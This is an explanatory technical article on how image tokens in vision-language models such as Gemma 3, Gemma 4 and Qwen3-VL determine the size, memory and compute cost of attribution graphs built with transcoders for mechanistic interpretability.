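# Image-patch token counts and the size of attribution graphs in vision-language models

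## What an attribution graph contains and how an image enters it

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a neural network produced one output. Its nodes stand for pieces of the input, features inside the network and candidate outputs. Its edges are arrows, each labeled with a number that gives the direct effect of one node on another. Each graph applies to a single prompt. The method comes from mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to describe the inner workings of trained networks in terms people can understand. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, set out the method for text. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) extended it to a model that accepts images as well as text.

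In one text example, Ameisen and colleagues prompted a small language model with the name of an invented organisation, "The National Digital Analytics Group", followed by an open bracket and the letter N. The model completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph for that output has three main paths, starting at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through features for the first letter of its word and ends at features that promote "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence on the output in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing where the model attends, a kind of effect that the method does not explain.

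### Features and transcoders

These models are transformers, which process a prompt as a sequence of positions. In a text prompt, each position holds one token, which is a word or part of a word. Each position also carries a vector, called the residual stream, that every layer adds to. Within a layer, attention first moves information between positions, and then an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. After the final layer, the model turns the vector at the last position into logits, one score for each possible next token.

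An attribution graph uses features as units instead of MLP neurons because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers explain this by superposition, meaning that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them. They therefore train a second network to separate the concepts, and its units are the features.

For attribution graphs the second network is a transcoder, a wide and sparse network that imitates one MLP. It takes the MLP's input x and computes

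z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), then output = W_dec z + b_dec

and training pushes that output towards MLP(x). Each feature thus has an encoder vector, which determines the inputs that activate it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. Sparsity means that only a few features are non-zero at a time. Yang and colleagues enforce this directly: at each position they keep the k largest activations and set the rest to zero.

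The better-known sparse autoencoder reconstructs a vector from itself, so it describes the network's state at one point. A transcoder describes a step of computation, from the MLP's input to its output. Graph builders prefer transcoders because any arrow between autoencoder features on either side of an MLP has to cross the MLP's nonlinearity, whereas a transcoder feature replaces that nonlinearity.

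Both of the image traces discussed here use Gemma-3-4B, an open vision-language model from Google with about four billion parameters. Yang and colleagues gave each of its MLPs a transcoder with k = 48 and 163,840 features, 64 times the 2,560 numbers in each of the model's vectors. Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, used 40,960 features per layer and k = 64. They also measured the share of the MLP output's variance that the transcoder failed to explain at different values of k. It was 0.051 at k = 32, 0.049 at both 64 and 128, and 0.054 at 256. Every active feature becomes a node, so on these figures raising k above 64 enlarges the graph without improving the reconstruction.

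Transcoders of this kind are per-layer, meaning that each imitates a single MLP and writes only to that MLP's output. Ameisen and colleagues worked mainly with cross-layer transcoders. A cross-layer feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so the reconstruction at layer ℓ sums over the features of layers 1 to ℓ. When several MLPs in a row strengthen the same concept, a per-layer graph tends to show a chain of similar features where a cross-layer graph can show one. However, a cross-layer transcoder has more decoder parameters than a set of per-layer transcoders, by a factor of roughly half the model's layer count, or about 17 for a 34-layer model (arithmetic).

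Both Gemma traces use a per-layer design. Yang and colleagues list this design as a limitation and report that their graphs contain many near-duplicate visual features. They suspect that the high density of features in image embeddings makes this problem worse for images than for text.

### The local replacement model

Replacing every MLP in the model with the transcoders produces a replacement model that only roughly matches the original. With the largest cross-layer transcoder for their 18-layer test model, Ameisen and colleagues found that the replacement and the original agreed on the most likely next token for 50% of test prompts. They had chosen prompts that the original answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which made the test harder. Small reconstruction errors at one layer disturb the next, and they compound.

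An attribution graph therefore describes something closer to the original, the local replacement model, which a researcher builds afresh for each prompt. The researcher runs the original model on the prompt and records three things:

- the attention patterns, meaning the weights with which each position draws on the others;
- the normalisation denominators, the numbers by which the model divides its vectors to keep them in range;
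- the reconstruction errors, the gap between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's version of it, at every layer and position.

The local replacement model holds the attention patterns and denominators fixed at their recorded values and adds the errors back as constants. Its activations and logits therefore match the original model's exactly on that prompt.

Once frozen, attention is a weighted sum, and division by a fixed number is a rescaling. Since the transcoders have already replaced the MLPs, the only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold at each feature, below which the feature stays at zero. The effect of one feature on the input to another is therefore linear.

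The added errors guarantee that the graph agrees exactly with the model on the prompt, so this agreement is no evidence that the graph has the mechanism right. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point but may differ from it elsewhere. Only experiments that change a feature and measure the result can test the mechanism.

Because attention is frozen, the graph also records which information moved between positions but not why the attention heads moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended. The model answers "B", and the graph traces the answer to little more than the token "B" in the list of options and a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because attention performed that step. Only further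 investigation outside the graph revealed three features that seem to fire on the correct option. Ameisen and colleagues report that this limitation made the graph "essentially useless" for many prompts. Image prompts seem vulnerable to the same problem. If a question concerns an object in one corner of a picture, the answer may depend largely on attending to the right image positions, which the graph doesn't explain.

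### Nodes and edges

The graph has four types of node.

| Node | What it stands for | How many there are | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | The vector that enters the first layer at one position | One for each position | Outgoing only |
| Active feature | A transcoder feature with a non-zero activation | One for each feature, at each position where it is active | Incoming and outgoing |
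| Error | The part of an MLP's output that the transcoder fails to reproduce | One for each layer and position | Outgoing only |
| Output logit | The score of one candidate next token | A few; Yang and colleagues take up to 10, enough to cover 95% of the probability | Incoming only |

Error nodes have no incoming edges because they are measured gaps. When much of the influence in a graph starts at error nodes, it can't be traced further back. Ameisen and colleagues encountered this with a request written in scrambled capitals and letters, where almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

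Active features matter most for the size of the graph. A node is a feature at a position, so one feature that is active at two positions makes two nodes, each with its own activation and edges. This has little effect in a short sentence but a noticeable one in an image. For example, if an animal covers 60 image positions in a photograph and a feature that responds to fur is active at all of them, the graph holds 60 nodes for what a person would call one observation. Some features are even less selective. In a survey of 10,000 captioned photographs, Damianos and colleagues found 45 features per layer that were active for all 2,413 tokens they compared.

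An edge runs from a source node s to a target node t, and its weight is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the virtual weight, the amount by which the target's input would change if the source's activation rose by one. For per-layer transcoders the virtual weight is a product of three things: the decoder vector of s, a matrix J, and the encoder vector of t. J adds up all the routes from the one node to the other through residual connections and frozen attention heads. It leaves out routes through other features, since those have edges of their own. With a cross-layer transcoder the same product is summed over every layer to which s writes before t reads. For embedding and error nodes, the node's own vector takes the place of activation times decoder.

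The incoming edges of a feature add up to its pre-activation h(t), the value it has before the threshold:

h(t) = sum of A(s→t) over all sources s

(Ameisen and colleagues print w in this sum where A belongs. The equation in Yang and colleagues is correct.)

This example has three nodes and uses invented numbers, with errors and bias terms set to zero. Node E is the embedding of an image token. Node F is a feature at the same position, a few layers up. Node T is a feature at a later text position, in a still higher layer.

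1. The edge from E to F has weight 2. F has no other input, so its pre-activation is 2. That is above its threshold of zero, and its activation is also 2.
2. An attention head connects the image position to the text position with a frozen attention weight of 0.5. Carried through this head and matched against T's encoder vector, F's decoder vector gives 3 and the embedding E gives −1, before the attention weight applies.
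3. The virtual weight from F to T is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and the edge weight is 2 × 1.5 = 3.
4. The edge from E to T has weight 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5.
5. T's pre-activation is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5.

In this example, the direct edge from the image token to T is negative, but T is active only because of the image token, whose path through F contributes +3. Removing the token lowers T from 2.5 to zero. A node's importance depends on all its paths to the output, direct and indirect, and the methods that prune a graph rank nodes on that basis.

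### From pixels to positions in Gemma 3

A vision-language model has to turn an image into vectors that can go in the same sequence as the text vectors. Gemma-3-4B does this with a vision encoder, a separate transformer of about 400 million parameters from the SigLIP family.

The model's image processor first resizes the image to 896 by 896 pixels. The encoder then cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches, and produces one vector for each patch. An averaging step merges each 4 by 4 block of neighbouring vectors into one, leaving a 16 by 16 grid of 256 image tokens.

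Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) confirms the input size, the 4 by 4 averaging and the 256 image tokens. Together, the averaging and the token count give 4,096 patches (256 × 16), and *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026), a study of features inside the encoder, states the same figure. The patch size of 14 pixels and the count of 34 layers in the language model come from Yang and colleagues.

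Each image token thus corresponds to a calculated area of 56 by 56 pixels in the resized picture. Its vector may also carry information from distant parts of the picture, because the encoder has its own attention layers.

*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (Gu, Sie and colleagues, 2026) describes how, after the averaging, the model projects the vectors into the space of its word embeddings. The language model then handles each image token like a text token, as a vector of 2,560 numbers at one position. An image can appear anywhere in the prompt. An example in Google's developer guide *Introducing Gemma 3* has two separately labeled image placeholders among lines of text. Each placeholder expands to 256 positions, so the two images fill 512, far more than the words around them.

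In Gemma 3, text tokens attend only to earlier positions, but image tokens attend to all the other tokens of the same image, before and after. Every edge in a text graph therefore runs from a position to itself or to a later one, while edges among the 256 positions of an image can run in both directions. Edges still always go from a lower layer to a higher one, so the graph has no loops. Yang and colleagues had to adapt their graph software to allow for attention in both directions.

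Gu and colleagues point out that image tokens cannot attend to a question that comes after the image. So if the image comes first and everything before it stays the same, the features active at the image positions are the same for every question. A different question about the image changes the text side of the graph and the influence of each image node on the answer, but not the set of image nodes in the full graph.

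The distance between the image and the answer also matters a little. In Gemma 3, five of every six layers are local, attending across only 1,024 tokens, and the sixth is global. By the pattern in Gu et al., the global layers are numbers 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30 of the 34. If a long document separates the image from the answer, only those five layers can carry information from one to the other in a single step.

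### Where the graph begins

In both Gemma traces, the graph begins at the image tokens. Like word embeddings in a text graph, they are source nodes with no incoming edges, and the vision encoder is outside the graph. Damianos and colleagues describe their paths as running from visual embeddings to text tokens within the language model. To show results on the picture, they convert each image token's index back into pixel coordinates. They call these areas "image patches", but each area corresponds to an image token, not to one of the encoder's 14-pixel squares.

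The relevant count for the size of the graph is the 256 image tokens, not the 4,096 patches. An experiment in the Gemma 3 report illustrates this, although Google DeepMind ran it for another purpose. They compared encoders with input sizes of 256, 448 and 896 pixels on a small Gemma model, averaging the output down to 256 image tokens wherever there were more. The score on DocVQA, a test of questions about scanned documents, rose from 31.9 to 45.4 and then to 59.8. The largest input had about twelve times as many pixels as the smallest (calculated from the input sizes), but the language model processed the same number of positions. Increasing the encoder's input resolution therefore doesn't enlarge the graph as long as the number of tokens after merging stays fixed.

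An image also takes up the same number of positions whether or not it is relevant to the question. Damianos and colleagues paired photographs with questions that need no picture, such as the sum of 20 and 30. Their traces showed hardly any connection between the image tokens and the answer. The image still filled its 256 positions, and a full graph would have to include all the features active there before anyone could see that they did not matter.

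An attribution graph that leaves out the encoder explains less of the model's behaviour. Yang and colleagues traced a case in which the model miscounts the fingers of a six-fingered hand. In their account, the encoder seems to deliver vectors that strongly emphasise a generic hand, and features in the language model then amplify "hand" and "five" over "six". The graph can support the second step but cannot explain the first, because it takes the image tokens as inputs without showing how the encoder produced them.

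To study the encoder, they used a different tool, attention rollout, which multiplies together the attention patterns of the encoder's last layers to estimate which areas of the picture contributed to each image token. The heat maps helped them label features, but they report that the maps sometimes miss the relevant region. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* trains sparse autoencoders on two of the encoder's layers, which yields features but no edges connecting them to the language model. A graph that included the encoder would have to cover 4,096 more positions in every encoder layer, sixteen times as many as the image has in the language model.

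Some newer models have no visual encoder for a graph to leave out. Gemma 4 12B feeds pixel patches straight into the language model, according to *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026), which tested it with budgets of about 260 and 1,120 image tokens. A graph for such a model could start at the patches and would contain all of the visual processing, so it would have to cover the positions where that processing happens.

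## Counting the image tokens in a prompt

Each image token fills one position in the language model, so estimating the size of an attribution graph requires an accurate count of image tokens. The count comes from the processor, the software that resizes an image, divides it into patches and lays out the token sequence. A researcher can get the count by running the processor without the model or any transcoders.

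The number of positions an image fills in a prompt varies widely between processors. A 1024 by 1024 pixel photograph fills 256 positions in Gemma 3 and about a thousand in Qwen3-VL, an open model family from Alibaba. In Gemma 4 it fills from 64 to 1,089, depending on a user setting. These counts, and all counts below without a named source, are calculated from each model's rules.

### A fixed count for every image

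The simplest processors resize every image to the same square. If the square has sides of S pixels, each patch has sides of p pixels, and the model merges blocks of m by m patches, then

image tokens = (S / (p × m))²

For Gemma 3 this gives (896 / (14 × 4))² = 16² = 256. A thumbnail and a poster get the same number.

LLaVA-1.5, a widely copied open model from 2023, worked the same way but without merging. At its usual input size of 336 × 336 pixels, with patches 14 pixels wide, an image filled 24 × 24 = 576 positions. That is more than twice as many as in Gemma 3, even though the image had only about a seventh as many pixels.

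The constants are specific to each model, even within a family. Google's developer guide *Vision understanding* lists input sizes of 256, 512 or 768 pixels for Gemma 3n and 224, 448 or 896 for PaliGemma 2. It also says that an image typically uses 256 tokens. For Gemma 4, that figure is correct only for some image shapes at one setting.

### Tiles and optional crops

A fixed square is a poor fit for a long receipt or a dense page, because the resize blurs small print. Tiling avoids this by cutting a large image into several tiles and encoding each one at full input size. The model usually also receives a small overview of the whole image, which shows how the tiles fit together. If one tile gives t tokens, then

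image tokens = t × (rows × columns + 1)

where the 1 is the overview. LLaVA-NeXT, the successor to LLaVA-1.5, used this scheme. With 576 tokens for each tile, a 2 by 2 grid and an overview come to 5 × 576 = 2,880, before any separators.

The InternVL family also uses tiles. If each tile is 448 pixels on a side, with 14-pixel patches and 2 by 2 merging, it produces (448 / 28)² = 256 tokens. An image cut into three columns and two rows then fills 7 × 256 = 1,792 positions, counting six tiles and a thumbnail of the whole image. Anyone tracing such a model should check these values and the maximum number of tiles in the configuration file of the exact version.

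The token count of a tiled image changes in jumps because the processor picks a grid that roughly matches the image's shape. Trimming a margin can turn a 2 by 2 grid into a 3 by 2 grid and add 512 tokens. Two versions of a picture that look alike can therefore produce graphs of quite different sizes.

Gemma 3 has an optional version of the same idea called pan and scan. It cuts an image into equal crops that don't overlap, resizes each crop to 896 by 896 pixels and encodes it like a separate image. The code in Hugging Face's *image_processing_gemma3_fast.py* has three settings for it: the smallest crop allowed, the largest number of crops, and the aspect ratio at which cropping begins. (Hugging Face is a company that hosts open models and maintains Transformers, a library for running them.) If the prompt holds the whole image as well as c crops, the count is

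image tokens = 256 × (c + 1)

so a page with two crops fills 768 positions instead of 256. Pan and scan is a choice made when running the model and has no effect on its weights. Two researchers can therefore trace the same model on the same page and get different counts.

### Native resolution

Qwen3-VL keeps an image close to its original size and lets the number of tokens vary. The Qwen team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how a small network merges each 2 by 2 block of encoder outputs into one image token, as in the earlier Qwen2.5-VL. For an image of height H and width W,

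image tokens = round(H / 2p) × round(W / 2p)

The Qwen3-VL counts here assume patches of 16 pixels, so each image token covers 32 by 32 pixels. A photograph of 1024 by 1024 pixels gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 tokens. Qwen2.5-VL had smaller patches, and if they were 14 pixels, the same photograph would give 37 × 37 = 1,369 tokens.

Under this rule the token count is proportional to the area of the image, so doubling both sides quadruples it. Scanning the same page at a higher resolution therefore produces a larger graph. The processor also accepts a maximum number of pixels and shrinks any image that exceeds it. The formula holds only below that limit, so the notes for any trace should include it.

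Qwen3-VL takes features from three levels of the vision encoder and, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, adds them to the vectors already present in the first three layers of the language model. This doesn't increase the number of tokens. But a graph of Qwen3-VL would need to account for image information that enters at several layers, whereas in Gemma 3 all of it enters at the first.

### A budget that the user sets

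Gemma 4, which Google released in 2026, lets the user choose a token budget, or upper limit, for an image. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists five budgets: 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120 tokens. The actual count is nearly always a little lower than the budget.

The vision encoder uses patches of 16 pixels and averages each 3 by 3 block into one image token, so a token covers 48 by 48 pixels. Before that, the processor resizes the image in three steps:

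1. It multiplies the budget N by 48² to get a target area in pixels.
2. It finds the factor that would scale the image to exactly that area while keeping its shape: f = √(N × 48² / (H × W)).
3. It multiplies both sides by f and rounds each one down to a multiple of 48.

The report illustrates this with an artificial budget of 10. The image becomes a 2-by-4 grid of 48-pixel blocks, the encoder processes 72 patches, and the language model receives 8 tokens.

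Dividing each side by 48 turns the procedure into a short formula, in which the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down:

rows = ⌊√(N × H / W)⌋, columns = ⌊√(N × W / H)⌋, image tokens = rows × columns

In Gemma 4, the number of positions an image fills depends on its aspect ratio, not its original number of pixels, so an icon and a poster of the same shape fill the same number of positions. The processor enlarges a small image to use up the budget, which adds positions to the graph without adding detail to the picture.

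For example, an A4 page is 1.414 times as tall as it is wide, so at a budget of 280 it has ⌊√396⌋ = 19 rows and ⌊√198⌋ = 14 columns, or 266 tokens. The next table applies the formula to all five budgets. The patch limits come from Hugging Face's *Gemma4 Unified* (2026), the documentation for the 12-billion-parameter model.

| Budget | Most patches before merging | Tokens for a square image | Tokens for an A4 page |
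|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 630 | 64 | 63 |
| 140 | 1,260 | 121 | 126 |
| 280 | 2,520 | 256 | 266 |
| 560 | 5,040 | 529 | 532 |
| 1,120 | 10,080 | 1,089 | 1,092 |

The same counts apply to the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, which has no encoder. It joins the pixels of each 3 by 3 block, while the other Gemma 4 models average their encoder's outputs over each block.

A trace should use the same token budget as the run it explains, because the budget changes how the model behaves. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* reports that the 12-billion-parameter model scores 88.4 at 1,120 tokens and 58.7 at 280 on InfographicVQA, a set of questions about charts and posters. On MMMU Pro, a test of college-level questions with images, the two scores are 69.1 and 67.7. At the lower budget, the model may answer a question about a poster incorrectly because it could not read the text.

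Matching the token budget requires care because the default depends on the software. The default is 280 in Hugging Face and in the Keras library's documentation for *Gemma4ImageConverter*, but 1,120 in the sampler in Google's Gemma library. On the page where Google publishes the 31-billion-parameter version, a contributor has proposed raising the default from 280 to 1,120. The same square photograph could therefore produce either 256 or 1,089 tokens under default settings, so it is safer to set the budget explicitly.

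### Several images and video

The rules above apply to each image separately, so a prompt with ten pictures can contain up to 2,800 image tokens when Gemma 4 is set to 280 per image.

Each image also adds a few tokens that mark where it begins and ends. For Gemma 3, the documentation of MaxText, a library for training and running language models, shows a start marker and an end marker around the image tokens, with a newline token on either side, for a total of 260 positions per image. The Gemma 4 processor code from Hugging Face (2026) adds only the two markers, so a square photograph at the default budget takes 258. Like any other position, each marker has its own features and error nodes.

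Video needs three more numbers: how many frames the processor samples, how many tokens each frame gets, and whether the model merges neighbouring frames. For F sampled frames, merged in groups of g,

image tokens = ⌈F / g⌉ × tokens per frame

where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up.

Gemma 4 keeps its frames separate, so g is 1. Each frame has a budget of 70 tokens, which the proposal to raise the budget for still images would not change. If the processor resizes frames the same way as photographs, a 16:9 frame gives 6 rows and 11 columns, or 66 tokens.

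Keras' *Gemma4CausalLMPreprocessor* layer uses 32 frames per video by default. If the processor spreads them over the whole file, a 30-second clip and a one-hour film both produce 32 × 66 = 2,112 tokens. The film's frames would be almost two minutes apart, so a graph built from the film's tokens could not show how the model used an event that fell between frames.

Qwen3-VL merges neighbouring video frames. A Transformers bug-fix note, *Fix incorrect timestamp calculation in Qwen3VL Processor*, distinguishes the setting that groups consecutive frames from the one that groups pixels within a frame. The counts here assume groups of two frames, so each image token from a video represents the same area in both frames, and a feature active at that token can't be assigned to either frame alone.

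Both models also add timestamps to the prompt as text. Gemma 4 places a timestamp in minutes and seconds before every frame, followed by the begin marker, the image tokens and the end marker. Its tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so a timestamp such as 00:05 takes at least five tokens. Qwen3-VL puts a timestamp before each group of frames. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* calls the resulting increase in length modest. Qwen2.5-VL conveyed time through its position encoding instead.

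Timestamps can be wrong without changing the number of image tokens. This happened with the bug in Transformers, where the processor used the spatial setting instead of the temporal one. A similar error can occur with the Gemma 4 code. If someone passes frames that are already sampled and leaves out the frame rate, Hugging Face's processor gives a warning and assumes 24 frames per second. Thirty frames taken one second apart would then carry only the timestamps 00:00 and 00:01, and the graph would trace the model's response to those incorrect times.

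Software limits can also restrict the number of image tokens in a prompt. The same Keras preprocessor has a default sequence length of 1,024 tokens and allows two images in a prompt. A full video of 32 frames at 70 tokens each needs 2,240 positions for the frames alone, so the user has to raise the limit. The sampler in the Gemma library has a default cache of 4,096 tokens, fewer than the 4,356 that four square photographs need at the highest budget. Qwen3-VL accepts up to 256,000 tokens of text, images and video combined, but a prompt will become too large for an attribution graph long before it reaches that limit.

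### The same inputs in three models

The table below compares Gemma 3, Gemma 4 at two budgets, and Qwen3-VL. Every entry is calculated and counts only image tokens, not markers or timestamps.

| Input | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4, budget 280 | Gemma 4, budget 1,120 | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One photograph, 1024 × 1024 pixels | 256 | 256 | 1,089 | 1,024 |
| One A4 page scanned at 150 dots per inch, 1240 × 1754 pixels | 256 | 266 | 1,092 | 2,145 |
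| Four photographs, 1024 × 1024 pixels each | 1,024 | 1,024 | 4,356 | 4,096 |
| A 30-second clip at one frame per second, 1024 × 576 pixels | 7,680 | 1,980 | 1,980 | 8,640 |

The entries rest on these assumptions:

- Gemma 3 runs with pan and scan off, and receives the clip as 30 separate images.
- Gemma 4 gives each video frame a budget of 70 at both settings for still images.
- Qwen3-VL uses patches of 16 pixels, rounds each side to the nearest multiple of 32, merges frames in pairs and stays below its pixel limit.

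No model uses the fewest positions for every input. Gemma 3 uses the fewest for a page, but almost four times as many as Gemma 4 for the clip, because it uses 256 tokens for every frame. Gemma 4 at the high budget uses slightly more positions than Qwen3-VL for a photograph of this size and about half as many for the page.

Scanning the page at 300 dots per inch would not change the three Gemma token counts but would raise Qwen3-VL's to about 8,500. A researcher who wants comparable graphs from Qwen3-VL should therefore keep the pixel size of the images constant, as well as their content.

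Markers and timestamps add few positions to still images. They raise the count for the four photographs from 1,024 to 1,040 in Gemma 3 and to 1,032 in Gemma 4 at the lower budget. They add proportionally more to video. In Gemma 4, each of the 30 frames has two markers and at least five timestamp tokens, which raise the clip's count by about a tenth, from 1,980 to at least 2,190.

### Reading the true count from the processed input

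The formulas are good enough for planning. Before a trace, though, the researcher should take the count from the processor's output, which already reflects every resize, default and marker. The processor reserves a place for each image token by repeating a placeholder in the list of token numbers, and the model later swaps the placeholders for image vectors. With Gemma 4 in the Transformers library, the processor's `apply_chat_template` method prepares the prompt. If the researcher sets it to return a dictionary of PyTorch tensors, here called `inputs`, three more lines give the counts:

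```python
ids = inputs["input_ids"]
image_tokens = (ids == processor.image_token_id).sum().item()
positions = ids.shape[-1]
```

The last line gives the number that matters for the whole graph, since it includes the question, the markers and the chat formatting. For a prompt with several pictures, *Gemma 4 模型-可变分辨率(令牌预算)*, a tutorial in Chinese, counts the placeholders for each picture separately. It goes through the list, counting placeholders, and records and resets the total at every end-of-image marker.

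Gemma 4 uses a separate placeholder token for video frames, so the code above would report no image tokens for a clip. The researcher also has to count `processor.video_token_id`. The total number of positions is correct either way.

For Qwen3-VL, the processor also returns a grid for each image or video, which gives the number of frame groups, rows and columns. The rows and columns count patches before merging, so the token count is the product of the three numbers divided by 4. A 1024 × 1024 pixel photograph has a grid of 1 × 64 × 64, or 4,096 patches, which become 1,024 image tokens.

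The most serious common error is forgetting to do that division, which inflates the count by a factor of 4 in Qwen3-VL, 9 in Gemma 4 and 16 in Gemma 3. The error is easy to make because of the names used in the software. Gemma 4's documentation calls image tokens "soft tokens", while the array called `pixel_values` holds patches.

The length of that array can also give the wrong token count. According to the documentation of vLLM, a program for serving models, the length is the largest number of patches that the budget allows. For a square photograph at a budget of 280 tokens, the array has 2,520 rows, although the resized image has only 2,304 patches. Dividing 2,520 by 9 therefore gives the budget of 280 instead of the true count of 256 tokens.

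Estimating the count from the original image's dimensions is just as unreliable. A photograph of 1024 by 1024 pixels has room for 21 × 21 = 441 whole blocks of 48 by 48 pixels, but Gemma 4 at the default budget first shrinks it to 768 by 768 and produces 256 tokens. Google's *Gemma 4* demonstration page on the token budget shows this resize for any uploaded picture. Hugging Face's code also has a function, `_get_num_multimodal_tokens`, that calculates the count from an image's height and width. Its second return value, `num_image_patches`, is always 1 for each image and is unrelated to the patches discussed here.

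The usual mistake with tiled models is to leave out the overview. In the InternVL example above, counting only the six tiles gives 1,536 tokens, which is 256 too few.

Padding and generated text can also add positions, regardless of any images. When a processor prepares several prompts together, it may pad the shorter ones to the length of the longest, so prompts for tracing should go through one at a time. The graph explains one output token, and every token the model generated before it also fills a position. This matters most for Gemma 4 in thinking mode, where the model generates its reasoning before its answer.

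Some older processors insert one placeholder for a whole image and leave the model to expand it, so the list of token IDs is too short. The number of vectors that enter the language model's first layer gives the correct count of embedding nodes, because the graph has exactly one for each vector.

The researcher should save the grid along with the token count. At a budget of 280, Gemma 4 gives 266 tokens to both an upright A4 page and a 4:3 landscape photograph, but the page has 19 rows of 14 tokens and the photograph has 14 rows of 19. If the tokens run row by row from the top left, the hundredth is in the eighth row of the page but the sixth row of the photograph. Using the wrong grid would place a feature over the wrong part of the picture, and the researcher could not detect the mistake from the count.

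## Estimating nodes, edges, memory and time

Three numbers determine the size of a full graph: T, the number of positions; L, the number of layers in the language model; and k, the number of active features at one position in one layer. A researcher can use them to estimate the graph's nodes, edges, memory and running time before loading a model. The estimates below are arithmetic unless a source is cited.

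The main example is Gemma-3-4B with the transcoders of Yang and colleagues, so L = 34 and k = 48. It compares a question of 20 text tokens with the same question placed after one image, which adds 256 positions for a total of 276. Both counts exclude markers and chat formatting.

### Nodes

With per-layer transcoders, each position has k features and one error node in every layer, plus a single embedding node. Therefore

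nodes = T × (Lk + L + 1) + logits

For Gemma-3-4B, each position has 34 × 48 = 1,632 features, 34 error nodes and one embedding, for a total of 1,667 nodes. The text question has 20 × 1,667 = 33,340 nodes and the image prompt has 276 × 1,667 = 460,092. Logits add at most ten nodes to either graph. The image prompt has about 14 times as many nodes as the text question because it has about 14 times as many positions.

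This is an upper limit. Yang and colleagues set negative activations to zero before they keep the 48 largest, so a position with fewer than 48 positive activations has fewer than 48 features. Every other position has 48, whether its image patch shows empty sky or part of a face.

Other transcoders let the number of active features vary. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) present *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for attribution graphs, which Yang and colleagues extended to handle images. The ready-made transcoders that Hanna and colleagues list keep every activation above a threshold, so k differs between positions. For such a transcoder, the researcher can run the prompt through the model once, count the non-zero activations and use the total in place of TLk. The library also supports transcoders with a fixed k, according to an update from Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring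 features and graphs.

### Edges

Edges between features run only from lower layers to higher ones, because the features in one layer all read the residual stream before any of them writes to it. With 34 layers there are 34 × 33 / 2 = 561 ways to choose a lower and a higher layer. For each choice, any of the k features at the source position can have an edge to any of the k features at the target position. This gives

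feature edges ≤ k² × L(L − 1)/2 × P

where P is the number of position pairs between which attention can carry information. A pair has a source position and a target position, and each position also counts as a pair with itself. For Gemma-3-4B, one position pair allows up to 48² × 561 = 1,292,544 edges.

In a text prompt, information moves only forwards, so the number of token pairs is P = T(T + 1)/2. Twenty tokens give 210 pairs and at most 271 million feature edges.

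The image prompt has three groups of pairs:

- 256² = 65,536 pairs within the image, because image tokens attend to each other in both directions;
- 256 × 20 = 5,120 pairs from the image to the text;
- 210 pairs within the text.

The total is 70,866 pairs, or at most 92 billion feature edges, about 340 times the limit for the text alone. If image tokens attended only to earlier positions, there would be 38,226 pairs, and the limit would be 182 times that for the text alone. Two-way attention therefore accounts for almost half of the possible edges.

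The number of pairs is the same whether the question comes before or after the image. But when the image comes first, the image nodes and the edges between them stay the same for every question. Those edges make up 92% of all possible edges, and a researcher who has saved them needs to compute only the edges into the new text and the output.

These totals are upper limits because many possible edges have weights close to zero. Yang and colleagues discard edges with weights below a small threshold. However, the totals omit edges from error and embedding nodes, which would add about 2%.

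### Memory

The simplest way to store a graph is an adjacency matrix, a square table with one row for each target node and one column for each source. Each cell holds one edge weight. If a weight takes b bytes,

memory = b × nodes²

Yang and colleagues ran their traces in bfloat16, which stores each number in two bytes. The matrix therefore needs about 2.2 GB for the text question and about 423 GB for the image prompt. The H100 GPU they used typically has 80 GB of memory, so the image prompt's matrix would fill more than five H100s.

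The formula also gives the longest prompt that fits in a given amount of memory. With 1,667 nodes per position and two-byte weights, the limit is 51 positions in 15 GB, 84 in 40 GB and 119 in 80 GB. This assumes that the memory holds only the matrix, not the model or the transcoders. Even then, one H100 could not hold the full graph for half of a Gemma 3 image.

*CodeCircuit* (2026) uses attribution graphs to judge whether model-written code is correct, and skips prompts longer than 550 characters. That limit is about 140 tokens, at roughly four characters per token, which is fewer than one Gemma 3 image contains. The limit doesn't transfer exactly to Gemma 3, because the paper's graphs come from Gemma-2-2B.

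Storing only the possible edges would not help much. In the text graph, about a quarter of the cells can hold an edge, because both the layer and the position must be in the right order. In the image graph the share is about 44%, because two-way attention removes the restriction on position for most pairs. A list must also record where each edge starts and ends. If each endpoint takes four bytes and the weight takes two, a list of every possible edge in the image graph would take about 940 GB, more than twice as much as the matrix. A list saves space only after the researcher has discarded most of the weak edges.

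Pruning comes too late to reduce the peak memory of a full graph, because it ranks nodes by their influence, which it calculates from the edges. But it makes the final graph much smaller. Ameisen and colleagues report that their default settings typically reduce the number of nodes by a factor of ten while reducing the behaviour explained by only 20%. The pruned image graphs of Yang and colleagues usually contain fewer than 2,000 features, under half a percent of the 450,432 that a full graph would contain. They never built the full graph because they capped the number of feature nodes.

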